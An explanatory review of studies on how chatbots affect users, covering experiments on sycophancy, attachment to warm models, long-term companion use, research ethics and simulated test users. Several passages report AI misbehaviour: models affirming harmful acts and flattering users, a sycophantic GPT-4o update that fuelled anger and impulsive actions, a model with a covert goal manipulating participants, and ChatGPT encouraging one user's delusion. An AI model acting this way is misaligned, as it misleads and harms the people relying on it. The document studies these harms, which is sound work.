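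The researchers first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

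Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats this as "49 percent more likely than a human", but the figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. The models' average was 48% above the human rate on requests for advice and 51% above it on the Reddit posts, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. These three numbers average about 49. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, because the researchers had chosen posts that the community condemned, so a relative increase can't be calculated there. People affirmed the user in 39% of requests for advice. If the gap is in percentage points, the models did so in about 87%, whereas a 49% relative increase would give 58%. The rates count only replies that clearly took a side, and a typical model gave just 885 of those on requests for advice.

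Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, chosen because GPT-4o had sided with the poster against the community. In the third, they chatted about a conflict from their own lives. Each participant got either a sycophantic reply or one that disapproved of their actions, and gave ratings on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed those ratings, with 95% ranges in brackets.

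| What participants did | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a dilemma and read a reply in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined a dilemma and read a reply presented as coming from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Discussed a real conflict over eight turns | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

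Repairing the relationship included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The researchers also read the letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one, possibly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. This analysis was exploratory, but its result is perhaps the easiest to interpret, because writing an apology is closer to making one than ticking a box is.

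These effects did not depend on the reply's tone or on who participants thought had written it. Participants trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. A "written by AI" label or a cooler tone would therefore be a poor safeguard here.

People who considered the adviser objective were more strongly affected, and sycophancy seems hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants rated the sycophantic and the disapproving AI as equally objective, and suggests this is because models rarely tell users outright that they are right. When one user described pretending to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years, the model called this "unconventional" and praised the motive. Similarly, DeepMind's participants gave the model with a covert goal an average of 3.7 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective on policy.

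### Disputes over the comparison

Perry's *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, accepts that sycophantic AI distorts social judgement. In a later letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agrees that training models to satisfy users may bias them towards agreement, but questions the comparison with people. Meng doubts that highly rated online comments reflect how people really treat each other, since "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). A close friend who heard about the same quarrel might well be kinder than Reddit commenters.

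In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues reply that no single human comparison can be perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid crowdworkers. They say it is an open question whether friends would be more or less flattering than the models. This seems a good defence of the claim that models favour the user, but a weaker one of the claim that users would get a more honest answer from somebody else.

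The three experiments don't depend on that argument, because they compare two kinds of AI reply. Their weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that none included a neutral reply. One group read approval and the other disapproval, so it's unclear whether the approval hardened people's positions, the disapproval softened them, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic model had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but they are close enough to suggest that much of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproval.

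Cheng and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the results, having found that people often took a neutral reply as quiet approval. If so, a neutral model may be about as bad as a flattering one, and only open disagreement may help. Under either explanation, a company that only removes flattery from its model shouldn't expect users to become as willing to apologise as the people who heard disapproval. An experiment could measure the effect of each kind of reply by comparing approving, neutral and disapproving replies with a fourth group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot.

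### Why approval is a bad guide

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to apologise. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

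Newer models still have this problem. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, from "objective" to strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the version with no special instructions, and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. People rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. For trust, they rated the objective version 3.73 and the version with no special instructions 4.26.

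However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher for approval than the version with no special instructions. The objective version may also have scored lower partly because of its tone, since the instructions changed the tone as well as how much the model agreed. The researchers measured accuracy in a separate test, so they can't tell whether anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

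People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect. People lost confidence in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the version with no special instructions. That is about ten more discussions in every hundred, with an adjusted odds ratio of 5.10. This loss of confidence could be harmful or beneficial, depending on how justified the confidence was.

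Relying on users' approval contributed to OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but good ratings in A/B tests persuaded the company to release it.

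An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, so it is a randomized controlled trial. OpenAI was probably right that users liked the new version, but it mistakenly treated liking as the outcome that mattered. A better design would keep the random assignment and add an outcome that a model can't improve just by pleasing people. For example, someone who doesn't know which version each user had could judge whether users' letters acknowledge the other person's side.

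### How much one session says about ordinary life

A sceptic could say that these findings don't matter much, because the participants are people earning a few dollars online who move a point or two on a scale and then leave.

The results give this objection some support. In DeepMind's policy experiments, the model's advantage over the cards was 14 to 18 percentage points for changing sides, 5 to 7 for signing a petition, and under 3 for donating. In the sycophancy experiments, willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined dilemmas but by 10% in the real conflicts. The effects were smaller when the stakes were more real, and they may be smaller still outside a study.

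DeepMind's participants also couldn't check what the model told them, as people ordinarily can. They had to stay in the browser window because they might otherwise have discovered that the campaign groups didn't exist. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The money staked in the finance experiments is an imperfect measure too, because people bet their bonus on whatever split they had finally chosen. Someone who had resisted the model and felt sure of their split would count the same as someone the model had persuaded.

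But the objection applies to some studies more than others. The 800 people in the live chats were paid, but they were discussing real quarrels with people they knew. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, about three-quarters of people said weeks later that they had followed what the model suggested, which suggests that conversations with a chatbot can affect what people do afterwards. The artificial setting can also lead a study to understate harm as well as exaggerate it. Someone deciding what to do with their savings would probably be more careful than a participant with a pound to stake, while someone who talks to a flattering chatbot every night is exposed to far more flattery than a participant whose conversation lasts eight turns.

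Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter across hundreds of millions of users. This is a good reason to take a small effect seriously if it lasts, but these experiments measured people within minutes of the conversation, so they can't show whether it does. A half-point effect on a seven-point scale also can't be converted into how many fewer people would apologise.

One-session experiments are more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for predicting how much harm either will do, because an artificial setting distorts the results for both in roughly the same way. To learn more about the harm, researchers could write to participants a week or two later and ask what they did. The live-chat experiment would have suited this follow-up well, since every participant had a real person to apologise to.

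## Measuring effects that build up over weeks

Following up with participants two weeks after a chat would show whether its effect lasts, but not what happens to someone who chats every evening for months. Emotional reliance, meaning an attachment that crowds out other people, takes time to develop, so researchers must measure the same people repeatedly to see it happen. They need a measurement from before people start using the chatbot, because someone who is lonely after a month of use may have been just as lonely at the start. They also need several measurements during the period of use, because an effect can fade as well as grow.

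*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, one with daily sessions and one with a single session. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart.

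| Study | Started | Finished | What the researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | 981 | Text or voice, type of topic |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily sessions | 2,028 | 1,820 | Warmth of the model, topic, memory |
| Kirk and colleagues, one session | 1,506 | about 1,300 | Warmth of the model, topic, memory |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 | 439 | Nothing |

Each study gives good evidence of cause only for the things in its last column.

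### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to type, to talk to a chatbot with a reserved, professional voice, or to talk to one with a more expressive voice. They also assigned people a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology), or no topic. That made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires covered loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the baseline included any attachment that formed in that week.

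The reported results changed between versions of the paper. The March 2025 abstract reports that voice chatbots "initially appeared beneficial" against loneliness and dependence compared with text, that this advantage shrank with heavy use, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. The revised version, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Its main finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that talking to a chatbot is healthier than typing is probably relying on the old abstract.

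The new abstract doesn't explain the change, but the first analysis had a weakness that could produce a false benefit. It compared voice and text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, even though the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.35. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the text group, whereas six minutes was about average for the expressive voice group. If keen users tend to be lonelier anyway, voice will look beneficial even if it does nothing. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not subsets matched on something that happened afterwards.

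The link between heavy use and worse outcomes doesn't show cause either, because participants chose how long they used the chatbot. Phang and colleagues, who also analysed this trial, found that people who socialized less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, which accounts for differences on the first day but not for later changes. If someone's relationship ended in the second week, they might well have seen fewer friends and talked to ChatGPT more, and the drop in socializing would be wrongly attributed to ChatGPT.

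Before-and-after scores can also mislead because of regression to the mean. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire during an unusually quiet week will probably look more sociable a month later, whatever they do in between. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is why people who started out less sociable tended to become more sociable, even though they also tended to be heavier users, and heavier users' socializing tended to fall.

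The trial includes a small test of whether extra minutes do harm. Random assignment to the expressive voice instead of text added almost two minutes of use a day. If extra minutes were harmful, that group should have ended up slightly worse off, but the revised abstract reports no significant difference. However, the added use was only about 50 minutes over the month, far too little to rule out harm from heavy use, and the voice may have had a benefit that cancelled out any harm.

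Over the trial, people became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other explanations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The study found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

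### Setting a model's warmth at five levels

Kirk and colleagues studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming personal experiences and showing personal interest in the user. They varied this behaviour by changing the numbers inside the model. Instructing the model to be warm or cold would have been the simplest method, but users can undo such instructions by asking for a different style.

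A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers to produce the next word. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one warm and one cold reply, to compute another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it at a middle layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to create five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from cold to warm.

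In tests with simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", models that had only been told how to behave shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A study with 297 people confirmed that they could tell the levels apart and that the replies stayed coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the vector's strength increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials. Some of the people who liked the warmer versions may have liked them because those versions agreed with them more.

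In the main trial, UK adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants discussed their own emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. People in the other trial had one session and answered the final questions roughly a month later.

### Liking and wanting

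Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two normally go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after they have stopped enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation, with ratings from 0 to 100 of how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting mainly with a weekly statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and called this measure separation distress.

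After the first session, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, at about the same rate. They never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful. A company that compared the versions after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. Companies typically collect the preferences they train their models on this way, and a short A/B test would also overestimate the advantage.

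Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. People who had used a warm version also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher, and believed slightly more strongly that AI is conscious. A single session had no significant effect on either answer a month later, so a one-session experiment would have missed both changes.

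The evidence that distress was higher with warm versions is stronger than the evidence that it grew faster. The steeper rise with warmer versions was only just significant (p = 0.045). Distress rose over the month with every version, but mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose both access for good and a job that paid £12 an hour. Losing the job can't explain why warm versions left them sadder, because everyone earned the same.

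To avoid relying only on what people said about their feelings, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave immediately. 44% said goodbye, though it took extra time for no extra pay. Kirk and colleagues say people were twice as likely to do this as after a single session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio, equivalent to 44% against about 28%. Goodbye rates didn't differ significantly on average between warm and cold versions of the model, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

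Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth. Separation distress, engagement and interest in future companionship all peaked at +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the displays of emotion may have put people off. The study tested only five levels, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score 100 commercial and open models for the same behaviour. The median model from 2025 scored about 0.28, not far from the level that produced the most attachment. A safety team that tested only the warmest version, assuming it was the worst case, would underestimate how attached users can become.

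Mitchell and colleagues predicted that people would treat models as more human once the models remembered earlier sessions. Memory did make AI seem somewhat more conscious (by 4.5 points), but it had little effect on most other outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it. Perhaps four weeks of short chats gave the model too little worth remembering. On this evidence, turning memory off would be a weak safeguard against attachment.

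### What four weeks did for well-being

At the end of the month, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people who had warm versions and people who had cold ones. The 95% range was −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects of warmth. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm version, but this benefit also shrank over the weeks.

That pattern may explain a more positive result in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and Uguralp, 2024), which found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, and that the benefit recurred over time. The study compared how lonely people felt before and after conversations, so someone could feel less lonely after every chat and still be as lonely at the end of the month as at the start.

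Kirk and colleagues also claim more broadly that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". This is less certain, because everyone in the main trial used AI. To compare a month of chatting with almost none, the researchers had to compare these participants with those in the single-session trial, and they had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. People who had spent the month discussing their feelings were no better off than the single-session group, but people who had debated policy were in slightly better emotional health. So the claim seems true of emotional conversations but doubtful for the others.

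The main trial assigned conversation topics at random, and there too people who discussed their feelings ended up worse off than people who debated policy, though the difference was very small (0.06 standard deviations). The researchers suspect that emotional conversations took the place of something more beneficial rather than doing direct harm.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, to look for a minority who were doing badly. 23.0% had come to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers call a dependency profile. They estimate that one more person would develop this profile for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. They call the 23 a "number needed to harm", a term from medicine. That seems too strong, because someone fits the profile if their liking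 fell and their sadness rose by any amount, and sadness rose in about two-thirds of participants.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed American adults who already used Character.AI, then surveyed them again a year later. These people had chosen their companions themselves and used them for much longer than any trial lasts. Those who used Character.AI intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second. People who used it intensively at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being a year earlier, and spent less time with other people in person.

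According to the paper's subtitle, sustained companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". The data can't establish that order, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and well-being that it is supposed to link. Losing touch with friends could just as easily lead someone to chat more. The estimated effect is also small. Someone who used the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively than average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower as a result of seeing fewer people.

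Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers scored their use as zero. Some may have quit because their lives had improved, which would make continued use look harmful. The results were similar when the researchers left out all 108.

It is much harder to account for the 743 people who never answered the second survey. About 704 of them were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, so hardly anyone who could be reached refused. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so the people who dropped out weren't a random sample.

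Losing this many people can create a false link between heavy use and unhappiness. Suppose a survey begins with 500 heavy users and 500 light users, and a year later exactly half of each group is unhappy, so heavy use makes no difference.

| Group a year later | People | Share who return | Number who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, happy | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Heavy users, unhappy | 250 | 40% | 100 |
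| Light users, happy | 250 | 44% | 110 |
| Light users, unhappy | 250 | 44% | 110 |

In the survey, 63% of the sample drops out. Among those who return, 67% of heavy users are unhappy, compared with 50% of light users, so heavy use looks harmful. If the unhappy heavy users had been the ones to drop out, the same dropout rate could have hidden a real harm. Nobody knows which case is closer to what happened with Character.AI, because that depends on how the people who dropped out felt a year later.

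Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which uses the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return, then adjusts the later results to account for this. The correction works best when it includes a factor that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. The researchers seem to have used the number of tasks each person had already completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. This factor isn't ideal, because people who do hundreds of paid surveys may also spend more time at home alone, which could affect their well-being. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from differences they didn't measure.

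Trials lose participants too. Fang and colleagues lost 61% of the people they enrolled, almost as many as the survey did. Each of their nine groups finished with at least 99 people, which suggests that no condition drove away many more people than the others, but the people who left might have reacted differently from those who stayed. Kirk and colleagues lost only about 10% and found no difference in dropout between the groups, which is a good reason to give their comparisons more weight.

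More frequent surveys make it easier to tell whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Because chatbot use predicted a later change on only one of two reasonable measures, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

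### What ten minutes a day leaves out

Safety teams worry most about people who use a chatbot for hours a day, but participants in these trials used one far less. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the month, and the heaviest user spent about 13 hours. Allan Brooks spent over 300 hours with ChatGPT during the three weeks in which it encouraged his delusion.

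Scaling up the results of short sessions won't reliably show how chatbots affect people like Brooks. More warmth increased attachment only up to a point, and the effects of more hours may not grow in proportion either. Heavy use becomes a problem when people can't stop, or when they chat instead of sleeping or seeing a friend, and a ten-minute session can't show either behaviour. Participants also couldn't choose a companion that suited them, and Phang and colleagues expect that people used the chatbot less emotionally than they would have if they had picked their own voices and topics.

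The MIT and OpenAI trial offers limited evidence about what leads to heavy use, because participants could keep chatting after their five minutes. Among the top tenth of users by time spent, the most common condition was the expressive voice with no set topic. The trial assigned both features at random, so this combination may make heavy use more likely. But the top tenth is only about 98 people, spread over nine groups.

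Another approach is to study what heavy users write elsewhere. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Reddit posts by Replika users with posts by other groups. The Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The university calls the work causal, but the researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started using one when they were lonely, grieving or going through the breakdown of a relationship. Any of these could make someone's posts sadder even without a chatbot. The comparison isolates the effect of Replika only if the other groups were going through similar troubles.

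Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to spend five hours a day with an AI companion, but they could recruit people who already do and ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for a month. If that half then slept better or saw more of their friends than the other half, the hours with the companion had probably been harming their sleep or social lives. The result would apply only to people willing to cut down, who may not be the people worst affected. The experiment could also harm participants, because some may depend on the companion to get through a bad night.

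## Protecting participants and using simulated people instead

Asking heavy users to cut down reduces their exposure to a suspected harm. Most experiments in this field increase exposure by giving people a model that may manipulate them, flatter them or make them attached to it, so researchers have to keep any harm small. Akbulut and colleagues take this limit from the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of principles for research on people. Under this limit, they could test whether a model swayed people's choice between two invented sleeping tablets, but not whether it could talk someone out of taking their heart medication.

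### Consent, deception and debriefing

Before a study begins, an ethics committee weighs the risk to participants against the value of the results, and can demand changes or refuse permission. Google DeepMind used an internal board chaired by independent academics. Kirk and colleagues, who studied a model's warmth over four weeks, got approval from both the UK AI Security Institute and a University of Oxford committee. All three bodies belonged to the organisations doing the research. This is normal, but a company that wants to release a model has more reason than a university to review its own studies leniently.

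Participants then normally give informed consent, which means agreeing to take part after learning what will happen, what the risks are and that they can stop. But people who know that a chatbot will try to manipulate them will be on their guard, so DeepMind's researchers deceived their participants. They told the finance group they were testing a new investment platform, and led the policy group to believe that the fictitious campaign groups were partners in the study. Ethics committees generally accept deception only if the study could not work without it, the risk is low, and the researchers tell people the truth afterwards.

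Telling participants the truth about a deception is called debriefing. DeepMind's participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. The quiz is a good idea because people who want to finish and get paid will click through almost anything. But understanding a deception doesn't necessarily undo its effect. Someone who learns that a sleeping tablet doesn't exist no longer has an opinion of it to correct, but the policies in the study were real, so a person who had changed sides on facial recognition might well keep the new opinion. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking for the rating again after the quiz, which would take almost no extra time.

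A month-long trial also needs monitoring while it runs. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. They received educational material every week, and at the end the researchers explained the study's aims and gave advice on relationships with AI. Of the participants, 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study.

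These figures are reassuring about sudden distress but much less so about attachment, because someone growing fond of a chatbot has no reason to press the button. The study's weekly questionnaires did detect rising sadness at the end of conversations. A team could choose a questionnaire score in advance at which a researcher would contact the participant. Some people also felt worse after saying goodbye to the model, including 15.8% of those who used the coldest version and 2.0% to 3.5% of those who used the other versions.

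### The people these studies leave out

These protections work best for healthy adults, who are also the people researchers mostly recruit. Everyone in the trials by Kirk and colleagues was 18 or over, although the researchers cite reports that as many as 70% of US teenagers use AI companions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied 1,131 Character.AI users, all adults.

Children generally can't consent to research by themselves, so researchers ask a parent. Most of the young people in the US survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, so a study that contacts parents first will miss many of the teenagers it most needs. Someone in a manic episode may be unable to weigh the risks of taking part, and a single bad reply could seriously harm someone who is suicidal. Even if nobody excludes people in crisis, a sample of the general population contains so few of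 them that an average will hide what happens to them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results.

Excluding these people from studies protects them from the risks of the research, but they can still use the product without anyone's permission. Donated chat logs, like those of the 19 people in delusional spirals, record harm that has already happened. A company that wants to know beforehand how its model responds to a suicidal 15-year-old has to test it with a substitute.

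### How closely simulated users resemble people

The usual substitute is a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person in a test conversation. Researchers give it a character and a goal, and it writes messages to the chatbot under test. An LLM judge then grades the chatbot's replies. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations without exposing anyone to a dangerous reply, but the results are only useful if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one.

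Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this at Carnegie Mellon University. They used 165 tasks from a standard test of customer-service chatbots for airlines and shops, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A language model normally plays the customer in this test, but the researchers had 451 people play the customer instead. They then compared these people's behaviour with that of 31 simulators talking to the same chatbot.

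They scored the resemblance from 0 to 100 on six aspects and averaged the scores. Four of the aspects are kinds of behaviour, and each of their scores is an average over several specific habits, calculated as

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (simulator's rate + people's rate).

If people were polite in 20% of messages and a simulator in 60%, for instance, the score for politeness would be 100 × 2 × 20 / 80 = 50. The other two aspects are how often the task succeeded and how users rated the service. The researchers also compared separate groups of people to set a realistic ceiling for the scores, because no two groups behave identically.

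| Aspect | People compared with people | Best simulator compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reacting to the chatbot's mistakes | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| How often the task succeeded | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Rating the service | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Simulated customers were generally too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the chatbot made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where a person would have complained. They also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better. Four models specially trained to imitate people did worse than the best general ones, with averages between 46.9 and 67.2.

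The average of 76.0 is a poor guide to whether a simulator is good enough for a particular test. Writing style accounts for over 40% of the best simulator's shortfall, but it may matter little when testing whether a chatbot gives out dangerous information. Simulators' kind ratings matter a great deal if the test relies on ratings. The participants were also acting and had no real flight to catch, so simulators could differ from actual customers by more than the table shows.

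Simulated users also behave differently from real ones in conversations with chatbots. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real conversations and gave seven simulators the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six of the simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users revealed more about their relationships, their past and their plans, gave more positive feedback and expressed more joy.

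Volunteering too much information is probably the worst of these faults for a safety test. In the Oxford medical trial, people often left out the detail that would have changed the advice. A simulator that includes that detail in its first message makes the chatbot look safer than it is. This may partly explain why the simulated patients that Bean and colleagues tested were a poor guide to the real participants.

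Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that some simulated users are too argumentative. Researchers therefore can't treat every result as a best case, as they could if simulated users were always too easy to deal with. Huang took 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had a model write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

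Luna seemed to react mostly to whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. This matters for sycophancy tests, in which a simulated user disagrees with the model to see whether it gives in. If the simulated user objects mainly when the model has made a mistake, the test measures fact-checking more than the model's ability to hold a correct position under pressure. Two Claude simulators distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as well as real users did, but after a challenge they pushed back roughly twice as often as real users, or more. Language models labelled all the messages, and one alternative judge found almost no difference between Luna and real users, so the numbers are less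 certain than they look. Huang's advice to check each simulator separately still seems right.

### More manipulation in simulated conversations

DeepMind's manipulation study allows a direct comparison of simulated and real conversations. The researchers had a model play participants who knew a lot or a little about the topic and resisted persuasion strongly or weakly.

| Instructions to the model | Replies with a manipulative cue, real participants | Replies with a manipulative cue, simulated participants |
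|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | not tested | 1.9% |

Using the simulated conversations to estimate how often Gemini manipulates people would have produced a figure more than twice too high. The researchers attribute this to simulated participants behaving differently from real ones. But because nobody would read the replies, they could also instruct the model to be more aggressive than would have been acceptable with people. That could also explain the high figure, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

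The simulation reproduced the pattern of manipulative cues much better than their overall rate. In both sets of conversations, telling the model to manipulate roughly tripled the rate, and the same three cues (appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and maligning outsiders) were the most common. The simulation also allowed an extra test in which the model had no side to argue for, and its replies rarely contained a cue.

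### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios about self-harm, abuse, medication, reliance on the chatbot and similar problems. Each scenario gives the teenager's opening message, the facts they might reveal later and what a safe reply would include. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the chatbot's replies against 22 criteria.

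When the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the simulated teenager. In one copy the teenager might accept a refusal, and in another they might press the chatbot to change its mind. The copies were identical up to that point, so any consistent difference in what followed must come from the teenager's reply. Researchers couldn't do this with a real teenager, who can't have the same conversation twice.

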